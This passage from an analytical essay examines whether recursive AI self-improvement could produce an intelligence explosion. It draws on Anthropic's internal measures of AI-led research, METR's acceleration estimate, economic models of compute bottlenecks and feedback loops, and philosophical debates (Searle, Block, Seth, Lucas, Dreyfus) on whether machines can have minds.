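Here $\varphi_e$ is the function that program $e$ computes. In effect, a program can contain and use a complete description of its own code. For example, a quine is a program that prints its own source code.

For self-improvement, the procedure has three stages. It simulates a program for at most $T$ steps, written $f_T$, evaluates the result ($V$) and modifies the code ($M$). The theorem then guarantees a program $\omega$ such that

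$$\varphi_\omega \simeq \varphi_{M(V(f_T(\omega)))}.$$

When $\omega$ runs, it simulates itself, evaluates its performance and outputs an altered version. If the altered version has the same structure, it can do the same, and so on. The *introspection threshold conjecture* is that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if its first self-improving program has this structure.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, any finite, self-contained program that can direct changes to every part of itself must carry a description of itself and a way to interpret that description. A program with the full structure they define can become any other program through a finite series of changes. They also show that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement, so they judge each program only on its first $T$ steps.

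Being able to reach every program is much weaker than being able to find a better one. A lemma in the appendix to Zhang and colleagues' paper uses a program that accepts every change and works through all possible contents for one part of its code. If that part were 100 bits long, it would have about $10^{30}$ possible contents, and checking them all at a billion a second would take 40 trillion years. Zhang and colleagues accept that their theorems don't guarantee better performance.

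The requirement that a program be self-contained is also demanding. The loop at Anthropic relies on stored files, other computers and people, so no single part has to contain a description of the whole. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model's description of its own weights could only be approximate, and that the errors would build up over many rounds. But an agent allowed to use its weights file could run an exact copy of its model and observe what it did. Only a shorter explanation of how the weights work would have to be approximate.

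Zhang and colleagues reviewed other people's experiments on present systems and found mixed evidence. Larger models are better at judging whether they know an answer. In one study, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests that the first had some information about itself that the records lacked. Researchers found no such advantage in another study of 21 models. Models that reflect on their answers sometimes become more confident in their mistakes. Zhang and colleagues call this patchy self-knowledge "quasi-introspection" and conclude that nobody has shown a current model to be above the threshold. Their review doesn't show that the threshold exists, which would require evidence that systems with better introspection go on improving for longer.

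People are a counterexample to any stronger version of the claim. A human brain can't recover a description of its own connections, and its genome describes only how to build it. By this standard people are below the threshold, yet they have built machines that outperform them at many tasks. If they can build one that is better than they are at designing minds, an intelligence explosion could start with designers who don't understand their own brains. Better introspection could still help an AI target its changes more precisely and gain more from each cycle.

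### How much of the research does AI do?

Most of the evidence about how far this loop has got comes from Anthropic's measurements of its own work.

| Measurement | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 |
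| Speed-up of code that trains a small model | About 3 times in May 2025 | About 52 times in April 2026 |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% in late 2025 | 76% in May 2026 |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 |

Merged code is code that the company has accepted into its shared codebase. The share counts lines regardless of their importance. Anthropic admits that an eightfold rise in lines "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the rise in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, nevertheless calculates that coding agents have more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's output, if the new lines are as good as the old ones and some standard economic assumptions hold (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagree with him.

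The benefit of having more code depends on its quality. Suppose, for example, that a researcher's output is proportional to the square root of the useful code she has, with everything else fixed. Eight times as much code then raises her output by a factor of $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8. If half of the lines are padding, only four times as much of it is useful, and the factor is 2.

In the speed-up test, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude now makes it 52 times as fast, but that figure depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a 52-fold speed-up in training real models. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all faced the same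 task.

The 26 per cent figure uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large pieces of work under close direction. Raj writes in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" when a task reaches AL4, meaning it can do most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

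According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff and agents did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. A model might overrate its own contribution, or take a confidently written record as proof that the job was finished.

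Claude's share can also rise without Claude taking over any existing work. If people do 100 tasks and Claude then leads 35 small jobs that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, its share is 35 out of 135, or 26 per cent, while people do as much as before. This happens to some extent. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes for a type of software error, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

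Claude has improved less clearly at deciding what to try. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had chosen a bad next step. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. It preferred the suggestion from Anthropic's best model to the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. This was an easy standard to beat because the researchers' choices were all bad ones. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

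### Has AI made progress faster?

In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's risk report from the previous month. It found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people answer such questions badly.

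A more recent METR study, the best estimate so far of what the loop has achieved, looked at how quickly the models themselves improve. METR's researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed staff and saw results from unreleased models and information about training and computing power. *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, an article in the Argentine newspaper Diario Popular, reports that they estimated Anthropic was advancing 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After allowing for other uncertainties, they widened the range to 1.3 to 3.

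METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that share. On these figures, AI assistance by itself would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. This estimate could be too high, because the index uses tasks that are easy to check, which may make the models look more capable than they are, and because progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying that it could help competitors, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

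The gap between fourfold productivity and less than twofold progress isn't surprising, because other parts of the work haven't sped up. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck. A later company report, summarised in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, shows that agents spend about 80 per cent of each session waiting for a person. A ten-hour session would still last 8.2 hours if the agent worked ten times as fast, but only two if people answered at once. Much of the waiting happens because one person supervises several agents, so total output can still rise. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* quotes an engineer who faces "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention."

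Anthropic argues that progress could keep accelerating even if people still choose the goals. It says most advances in AI are small and come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so choosing directions would be a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share were 5 per cent and everything else became instant, research could run up to 20 times as fast. The time agents spend waiting for people suggests that people's share of the time is much larger at present, but much of that time probably goes on checking and approval, which AI could partly take over. Anthropic already uses an automated reviewer, which it estimates would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot.

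A loop that makes research 1.7 times as fast leads to an intelligence explosion only if each model's help also outweighs the growing difficulty of the next improvement. One estimate covering about a year can't show whether it does. METR found that growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, but the company was still adding computers, and according to NDTV the company had tripled in size within a year. To learn whether the loop could sustain itself, researchers would need to know how much each new model adds when the number of chips and people stays the same.

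Anthropic hasn't published a breakdown of how much recent improvement came from the loop and how much from computing power, data or human research. Tom's Hardware noted its absence from *When AI builds itself*. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence in general as too thin to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, since nearly all of it depends on what companies choose to release. An intelligence explosion may therefore be hard to detect in advance or to rule out.

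## Do chips, energy and experiments limit machines as biology limits brains?

AI systems need chips, which somebody has to build and power. Suppose a company's computers can run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher at full speed. Engineers could make another copy in minutes, but unlike a child, who is born with her own brain, the new copy would have to wait for a free processor or slow the others down.

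Making the model more capable doesn't remove this limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* considers a model that learns to do more kinds of research but needs as much computing as before for each task. Its owners can spread the same processors over more work, but they get more AI researchers only if each one needs less computing or if they buy more chips.

The copies also compete with their own experiments for computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took 10 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and experiments took the rest. The supply of chips and the need for experiments might therefore limit machines much as skull size and the length of childhood limit brains. Whether they do depends on how fast engineers can add chips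 and how far better thinking can replace experiments.

### Three feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues, writing for the research organisation Forethought, describe three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI systems improve algorithms, training data and the methods for using a trained model. In the chip technology loop, they take over the research of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, and TSMC, which makes them. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials, build the factories and run them.

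Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first, then chip research, then chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can record how their own staff do it. In chip research, experts at other companies pass much of the knowledge on to apprentices, and experiments need real materials. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to develop.

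The table compares the loops with a human generation of 25 years. The three-year figure for building a factory is an assumption, since Davidson and colleagues say only that it takes years.

| Loop | Main delay | Cycles in 25 years | Chance that the loop alone could sustain acceleration | Possible growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a model, about 3 months | 100 | about 50% | a trillionfold |
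| Chip technology | Making as many new chips as already exist, about a year | 25 | about 65% | a millionfold |
| Chip production | Building factories, say 3 years | 8 | about 80% | a hundred-thousandfold |

A loop accelerates if doubling its research or labour more than doubles its output. For chip technology, doubling all the inputs has historically led to about five doublings in the computing power a dollar buys. For chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so even a small improvement in the robots would make the loop accelerate. Chip production, the slowest loop, therefore has the best chance of sustaining an explosion. Davidson and colleagues put the chance at about 90 per cent if all three loops run together. Their estimates are rough judgements that leave out regulation and war.

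A shortage of chips might therefore delay an intelligence explosion without preventing it. In one of their scenarios, the software loop stalls and progress continues at about its 2020 to 2024 pace until robots are building factories. Progress then accelerates until AI development doubles its effective computing power every few months or faster. Even the slowest loop would repeat about eight times in the time it takes a child to grow up.

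The last column measures "effective compute", which counts better software as if it were extra hardware. In recent years, a step like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 has taken about a thousandfold increase, so a trillionfold increase would be four such steps. The software estimate also relies on a comparison with brains. Davidson and colleagues suppose that the first AI to match the best people takes $10^{29}$ operations to train, while a person learns with about $10^{24}$. Catching up with the brain would account for five of the twelve factors of ten, and the other seven are a guess about how far software could go beyond it.

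Some animals also reproduce quickly. A fruit fly becomes an adult in seven days in a warm laboratory, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Two flies could therefore become 202 in eight days, doubling roughly every day. Davidson and colleagues cite this as evidence that robots might one day double the stock of chips within days. They add that nobody can load new software into a fly's brain, and that chips flexible enough to run different software might take longer to make. The example also shows that long childhoods are a feature of human brains and not of neurons in general.

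### Can more researchers replace experiments?

Suppose each experiment needs one researcher and one unit of computing. A laboratory with 100 of each can run 100 experiments at a time. If it hires 100 more researchers, it still runs only 100, because it has no computing for the others to use. Economists call inputs like these complements. If the extra researchers could design better experiments and get the same results from fewer of them, researchers and computing would be substitutes.

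The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is 0 for perfect complements, and inputs count as substitutes when it is above 1. If both inputs matter equally, a standard formula for research effort is

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma},$$

where $K$ is computing and $L$ is researchers, human or artificial. The table shows what happens to research effort when computing stays at 1 and only the number of researchers rises.

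| $\sigma$ | Twice the researchers | 10 times | 100 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.33 | 30 | none |

Doubling the number of researchers makes a similar difference in the last three rows, so we can't learn much from small changes about what a hundredfold increase would do. But an intelligence explosion would involve very large increases.

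In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu apply this to the growth model. If $\sigma$ is above 1, the condition is still that $\lambda$ must exceed $\beta$. If $\sigma$ is below 1, research effort has an upper limit, and an explosion with fixed hardware requires $\beta$ to be negative, meaning that improvements get easier as AI advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

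They estimated $\sigma$ from the choices of four AI companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data run from 2014 to 2024 and contain 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. Headcounts came from a commercial database, wages from company accounts and job advertisements, and computing costs from the rental prices of chips. A company that wants to keep costs down will use more computing per employee as computing gets cheaper relative to wages. The size of this response gives the elasticity:

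$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant},$$

where $H$ is the number of employees, $w$ is the wage and $r$ is the price of computing.

This version gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes computing and researchers strong substitutes. A second version, whose input was the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, gave −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so researchers and large experiments looked like almost perfect complements.

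The same facts can support both answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper while wages stay the same, and a company uses 100 times as much computing per researcher. It has shifted strongly towards the cheaper input, so $\sigma$ is 2. But suppose the largest models have also grown a hundredfold. A full-size experiment now costs ten times as much, and the company still runs the same number per researcher. It hasn't replaced any of these more expensive experiments with researchers' thinking, which is now relatively cheaper, so $\sigma$ is 0.

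The answer therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they can, the first version is closer to the truth. Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right, and both have problems. If the first were correct, accounting for the size of the largest models shouldn't have changed the result, but it changed it completely. The second relies on very weak data. Whitfill and Wu used a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 to set research computing at a third of training computing for every company in every year, so in their data the number of full-size experiments a company can run never rises.

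The study describes its results as qualitatively similar in every check, but calculating computing prices another way lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1. Because it has so few observations, the study is more useful for showing what researchers need to measure than for settling whether experiments are a bottleneck.

AI systems doing research might also get better at predicting how a large model will behave from tests on small ones. They would then learn more from each unit of computing, which would ease the bottleneck even if the second version is right. We can't tell from data on human researchers how much better AI would be at this.

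### Is the loop strong enough now?

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a later paper, treats research tasks as complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 taken from earlier work on AI and the economy. An explosion is still possible because AI keeps taking over tasks that only people could do. Each time the length of task AI can handle doubles, it takes over about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. This happens fast enough for an explosion in 85 per cent of the simulations.

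Efficiency is the weaker part because, on the central estimate, each doubling of research leads to 1.07 doublings in the amount of work AI can do with a given amount of computing, barely above the 1 needed for an explosion. The 95 per cent range runs from 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of the simulations, but that figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. The model also omits the need for experiments, so it leaves Whitfill and Wu's question open.

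Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the whole loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which then make research more productive. They use Epoch AI's index of models' general capability. With chips and staff fixed, progress accelerates only if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. So the loop doesn't yet seem strong enough to sustain itself, though they think it is strengthening. They call this a rough calculation, and both numbers could easily be wrong.

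Progress might also come in spurts. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, training as a whole becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Training can't become more than twice as efficient until AI learns to improve the other process too. A laboratory could therefore see an acceleration that stops after a year or two.

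These calculations keep the number of chips fixed, but a company with better AI can earn more and buy more chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and their colleagues model a network in which progress in one kind of research helps the others, and economic growth pays for more research of every kind. In their simulation, AI takes over all software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and modelled growth becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. Feedback loops that are too weak to cause explosive growth alone can therefore cause it together, though this would require a lot of construction as well as programming.

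### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad doubts that any of these loops could keep accelerating for long enough to bear out the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He gives five reasons, one of which is falling research productivity.

He also argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, because the growth has to be both fast and sustained. A 1960 model predicted that the world's population would grow ever faster and reach infinity in 2026, but growth slowed, and there are now a little over 8 billion people.

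Two more of his reasons concern bottlenecks and physics. By Amdahl's law, the parts of an algorithm that engineers can't speed up limit how fast the whole algorithm can run. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them into a chip makes it harder to keep cool.

Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains.

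Chess is a weaker example of slow progress than it looks, because players' ratings are on a logarithmic scale. A player with a 400-point lead can expect to score ten points for every one the weaker player scores. A program whose rating rises steadily therefore multiplies its advantage over a fixed opponent by ten with every 400 points it gains. Whether such progress counts as slow depends on the scale, which is a problem for Chalmers's argument too. But Thorstad could fairly reply that people who predict a thousandfold rise in intelligence need to say what they would measure.

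The forum post *rebooting the singularity* introduces a reply that its author wrote with Tom Davidson. They argue that a weak version of the hypothesis is much easier to defend than a strong one and nearly as worrying. Slower growth could still matter. By Thorstad's own arithmetic, intelligence that doubled every two years would rise a thousandfold in twenty years. Thorstad says most writers have something faster in mind, but Chalmers's "soon after" allows decades.

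In the comments on the post, a reader objected that a second copy of an AI isn't like a second researcher, because it has the same ideas. The post's author replied that a growing company has to hire less and less able people, whereas copies of an imaginary engineer called Ava would all be as good as the original, and could retrain and develop different ideas. The reader accepted that a few copies would help roughly in proportion to their number, but expected a large company made up only of Avas to share all her blind spots. This seems right, and Hanson had the same worry about copies of emulated people.

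Thorstad has good reason to say that nobody has shown the growth would last through many cycles. But he also says it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, which is hard to reconcile with software estimates that fall on both sides of the threshold.

### Would a faster society be more intelligent?

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter asks who would notice an intelligence explosion. He imagines a society of minds in a simulated world. If faster computers sped up the minds and their world equally, the inhabitants would notice no change unless they could see outside, where everything would seem to slow down. Outsiders would see a society moving too fast to follow. Neither group would have clear evidence that anyone had become more intelligent.

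If the owners sped up only the minds, the inhabitants could think longer about everything they saw, but would see less in each hour of thought. Hutter suspects there is a limit to what anyone can work out from a fixed amount of information. If the owners used the new computers to run more minds instead, no individual would become cleverer, though the society might, as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant.

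A society running at a thousand times normal speed could change the outside world even if it felt no different to its members. It would do a century's worth of mathematics in about five weeks. Its chemists would gain much less if they needed real chemicals, because a reaction that took a week would feel to them like 19 years.

Hutter also thinks an intelligence explosion is implausible on a fixed amount of computing power, even with better algorithms. He gives little argument for this, and the estimates for the software loop don't settle whether he is right. He is equally brief about brains, saying that physical and biological limits probably rule out an explosion through drugs or genetic engineering.

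Hutter's discussion of a ceiling on intelligence applies to minds of every kind. In noughts and crosses, a perfect player never loses, and more intelligence cannot improve on that. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it would take far more computing power than anyone could build. Hutter also uses a formal measure of how well an agent achieves goals in a wide range of environments, and this measure has a maximum too, because it scores every agent between 0 and 1. But the world is much more complex than chess, and a ceiling that nobody could get near would not stop an explosion in practice.

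### Which limits apply to every mind?

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Sebastian Benthall (2015) looks for limits in prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. A mind can predict better by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from better assumptions, or getting better data. Calculations can't be more than perfectly accurate, and their speed depends on hardware. Better assumptions require evidence, which a mind has to get from the world. Benthall concludes that a mind can't improve very far by rewriting itself alone.

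This is true of brains as well as programs. For example, it takes about 10,000 tosses to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 51 per cent of the time, however clever the observer is. But Benthall doesn't show that present AI is near the limits he describes, and he lists the difficulty of getting better data as unknown. Engineers can also use evidence to improve a neural network's starting assumptions, by testing different designs and keeping the best.

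| Limit | Affects machines? | Affects brains? | What could ease it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvements get harder to find | Yes | Yes | More or better researchers |
| Waiting for experiments and data | Yes | Yes | Choosing experiments better and running them side by side |
| A maximum possible intelligence | Perhaps | Perhaps | Nothing |
| Supply of chips and electricity | Yes | No | New factories and power stations, or more efficient software |
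| Growing up and education | No | Yes | Treatments that work on adults |

The limits that brains and machines share don't slow them equally. Testing a new brain means waiting for a child to grow up, and improvements may get harder to find at different rates for each.

Money can ease a shortage of chips far more easily than it can shorten the time a person takes to grow up. The total number of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At that rate it grows elevenfold in two years, whereas a research workforce growing by 4 per cent a year would take about 61 years. The number of chips can't keep growing that fast for long, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that shortages of power or capital may slow it. Further acceleration would then depend mainly on improving software, and it is still unclear whether better thinking can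 replace larger experiments in that work.

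## Does intelligence depend on a living body?

Adding chips speeds up research only if the programs running on them can do the research. Some philosophers and scientists doubt that machines could ever have minds like ours. Their doubts conflict with the substrate-independence of intelligence, the claim that intelligence can exist in different materials. But some doubt that machines could be conscious, while others doubt that they could do the work. A machine that felt and understood nothing might still design a better successor, so a lack of consciousness wouldn't rule out an intelligence explosion, though an inability to do the research would.

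### Answers without understanding

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a locked room with a rulebook in English for handling Chinese characters. People outside push questions in Chinese under the door. He matches the shapes against the rulebook, copies out the shapes it lists as a reply and pushes them back. The people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but Searle doesn't understand a word. A computer also follows rules for handling symbols, so he concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding. Critics reply that the room as a whole understands Chinese even if the man in it doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, leave the room and still not understand Chinese.

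A year later the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table. The machine would talk like a person, but Block thought it had no intelligence, because intelligence depends on how a system produces its replies. Nobody could build the table, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{400}$ strings of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms.

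Chalmers disagrees with both arguments because he thinks a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would also have a mind. When he discusses an intelligence explosion, though, he sets this disagreement aside by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour. A machine that produced superhuman designs would transform the world whether or not it understood them.

This reply works against Searle because his story assumes that the answers are good. If someone pushed a request for a better chip under the door, a good design would come back. Block's machine would also count as intelligent on Chalmers's measure, but whoever wrote its table would have had to work out every answer in advance, including the design of any successor. A machine that finds designs nobody has thought of must therefore work out some of its answers itself.

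### Must a conscious mind be alive?

More recent arguments start from biology. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth distinguishes intelligence, which he defines as what a system can do, from consciousness, which a system has if there is something it is like to be that system. He notes that Alan Turing made a similar distinction in 1950, writing that nobody needed to solve the mysteries of consciousness before asking whether machines can think. Seth argues that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them.

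Seth mainly argues against computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness. He doubts that anyone could separate a mind from its brain the way programmers can separate software from the computer that runs it. For example, neurons signal with nitric oxide, which spreads freely through cell membranes instead of travelling along connections. A silicon brain would need to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some of a neuron's electrical spikes also seem to protect the cell from harmful by-products of its metabolism, so its signalling is tied to its survival.

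These details matter for a thought experiment that Chalmers uses, in which surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. Her behaviour never changes, and it seems odd that her experience should fade while she still describes it as vivid. Chalmers concludes that the silicon brain would be conscious. Seth reports Block's objection that the argument assumes its conclusion, because if consciousness depends on the material, her experience would change whether or not she noticed. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith doubts that the parts could match real neurons, in which case her behaviour would change too.

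Godfrey-Smith's point could therefore become an objection about capability, but different behaviour isn't necessarily worse. An AI doing research doesn't have to think the same thoughts as a particular woman, as long as its thoughts are as useful as hers. Today's language models don't imitate anybody's neurons.

Block himself now distinguishes reasoning from consciousness. On the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape in January 2026, he separated the role a process plays from the mechanism that carries it out. An abacus and an electronic calculator can both add two numbers, but they use very different mechanisms. Block thinks there is a good case that a machine carrying out the computations involved in reasoning really is reasoning. Consciousness, he suggests, may be more like freezing, which a computer can simulate without anything turning to ice. He finds the view that consciousness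 requires biology about as plausible as the computational view, but says he has no strong evidence for the biological view.

One objection is that the realizers might be doing computations of their own. Block replies that the processes stop being computational at some deeper level, according to *Does consciousness require biology?*, a SelfAwarePatterns blog post about his recent paper. A keynote abstract from ESPP (2026), a conference on philosophy and psychology, goes further and argues that roles and realizers can't be separated at all in living, conscious beings.

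Other arguments treat self-maintenance as essential. A living cell keeps rebuilding itself and would fall apart if it stopped, a property biologists call autopoiesis. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, argue that only a system of this kind can be a subject of experience. They imagine an AI that mimics human emotion perfectly and begs for its life while competing with a premature baby for the only power socket, and they would unplug the AI. Their argument concerns what people owe such a machine, and it would not show that the machine couldn't design another one.

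None of these views is close to settled. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers in which 25 per cent expected conscious AI within ten years and 70 per cent expected it by 2100. Seth briefly mentions a possibility that matters more for an intelligence explosion in machines, which is that some forms of intelligence may need consciousness. If they do, and if consciousness needs life, then there are things a digital machine could not do. Chalmers's behavioural definition would not avoid this problem, because a machine without consciousness would lack some of the behaviour that the definition counts as intelligence.

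### Does Gödel's theorem set a limit for machines?

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that no machine can equal a human mind. Let $F$ be a set of axioms and mechanical rules for proving statements about arithmetic. If $F$ is strong enough, Gödel showed how to write a sentence $G$ that amounts to "$F$ can't prove this sentence". If $F$ proved $G$, then $G$ would be false. So if $F$ is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, it can't prove $G$, and $G$ is true. Lucas concluded that people can see that $G$ is true for any such $F$, while a machine working by $F$ can't.

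The trouble is in the word "if". People know that $G$ is true only if they know that $F$ is consistent, and a machine working by $F$ can get just as far, because

$$F \vdash \mathrm{Con}(F) \rightarrow G.$$

In words, $F$ proves that if $F$ is consistent, then $G$ holds. To do better than the machine, people would have to be able to tell whether any system a machine might use is consistent, including one complicated enough to do everything people can do. They aren't reliable at this. Gottlob Frege, for example, trusted the axioms on which he had built arithmetic until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them.

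Roger Penrose's claim about quantum processes in the brain also rests on Gödel's theorem. Chalmers rejects the argument, and adds that even if it were right, engineers could use the same processes. An example in Seth's paper makes that reply more believable. The computer scientist Adrian Thompson configured chips by artificial evolution, keeping the configurations that did a task best. Trial and error found physical effects that nobody had designed in: some configurations depended on where their components were relative to the power supply, and others on the temperature of the room.

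Chalmers's reply would keep human-level AI possible, but the resulting machine might lack the ease of copying that makes software a promising route to an intelligence explosion. Thompson's chips illustrate the problem, because a configuration that depends on the exact layout of a chip or the temperature of a room is hard to move to another chip or room. A mind that stored what it had learned in quantum states could be even harder to copy, since physics forbids an exact copy of an unknown quantum state.

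The AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord makes another version of the argument. He places ordinary computers at one level of computing power and human minds at a higher one, and argues that nothing at the lower level can create anything at the higher. Chalmers answers that intelligence isn't the same as computational level. If people are at the level of ordinary computers, then so are mice, apes and Einstein, which leaves plenty of room for improvement within that level. A program might even build a machine at the higher level by sending ordinary instructions to a factory, which could assemble a device that exploits a non-computational process in nature. The program would need to know how to build the device but wouldn't have to compute what it does.

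A digital computer also can't reproduce every continuous or chaotic process exactly, as Seth points out. A simulated brain would gradually drift from the original, much as two weather forecasts with slightly different starting conditions do. This would matter less to a laboratory that wanted another good researcher than to someone who wanted to predict her own future thoughts.

Chalmers takes more seriously the possibility that something non-physical, which nobody can copy or create, affects the brain. He thinks there is little evidence for this but considers the question open.

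### Skill, understanding and culture

In 1972 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that programs which follow explicit rules could never match human skill. A chess master usually sees a strong move without working through rules, and a good driver can't write down everything she does. Chalmers replies that Dreyfus's argument doesn't rule out other types of machine, such as neural networks, which learn from examples.

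Present AI systems are machines of that type. On Mindscape, Block described how language models can state the rules of arithmetic without using them to calculate. GPT-3 got only about 20 per cent of three-digit multiplications right, and a later model wrongly ranked 5.11 above 5.9. In unusual chess positions, models have also moved pieces through other pieces. These were failures to follow rules, which computers were supposed to be good at. Dreyfus seems to have been right about much of human skill and about the AI of his day, but his argument doesn't count against a machine that learns skills in a different way.

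The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield doubts that a machine could understand. *Introduction* (Awret, 2012), which opens a journal issue on Chalmers's paper, summarises her view that the brain doesn't work by computation and that consciousness is crucial for understanding and wisdom. She accepts that replacing neurons with silicon is logically possible but thinks we can learn nothing about real brains from this. Chalmers replies that "understanding" can replace "intelligence" throughout his argument. If people can create a machine with human-level understanding, they can improve it, and the improved machine can create one that understands more.

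This only shifts the disagreement to whether such a machine can be built. He expects one because he thinks engineers could emulate a brain or repeat what evolution did, but Greenfield denies that an emulation would capture what matters. The reply is stronger on the later steps, because nothing in her view suggests that once a machine had some understanding, it would be harder to extend than other abilities.

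In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argues that intelligence grows out of a constant, rich exchange between senses, muscles and the outside world, so it can't arise in a closed box. He expects superhuman intelligence to come only from a "Global Brain", a network of people and computers. The psychiatrist Chris Nunn makes a similar argument about culture. Chalmers answers that engineers can give an AI a robot body and the company of other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain together with its surroundings. He allows two centuries for the brain and another century for the body and surroundings.

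Three centuries is still "before long" in his sense. But if each new mind had to learn by handling real objects, it couldn't learn faster than the objects move, and cycle time would become a problem for machines too. Copying would help. If a mind needed 20 years of physical experience, a thousand robots that pooled what they learned could gather it in about a week. This assumes that the lessons can be learned in any order, but often they can't, since a child has to learn to hold a spoon before she can cook with it. Even so, the robots could pass on what they had learned, so their successors wouldn't have to start from scratch.

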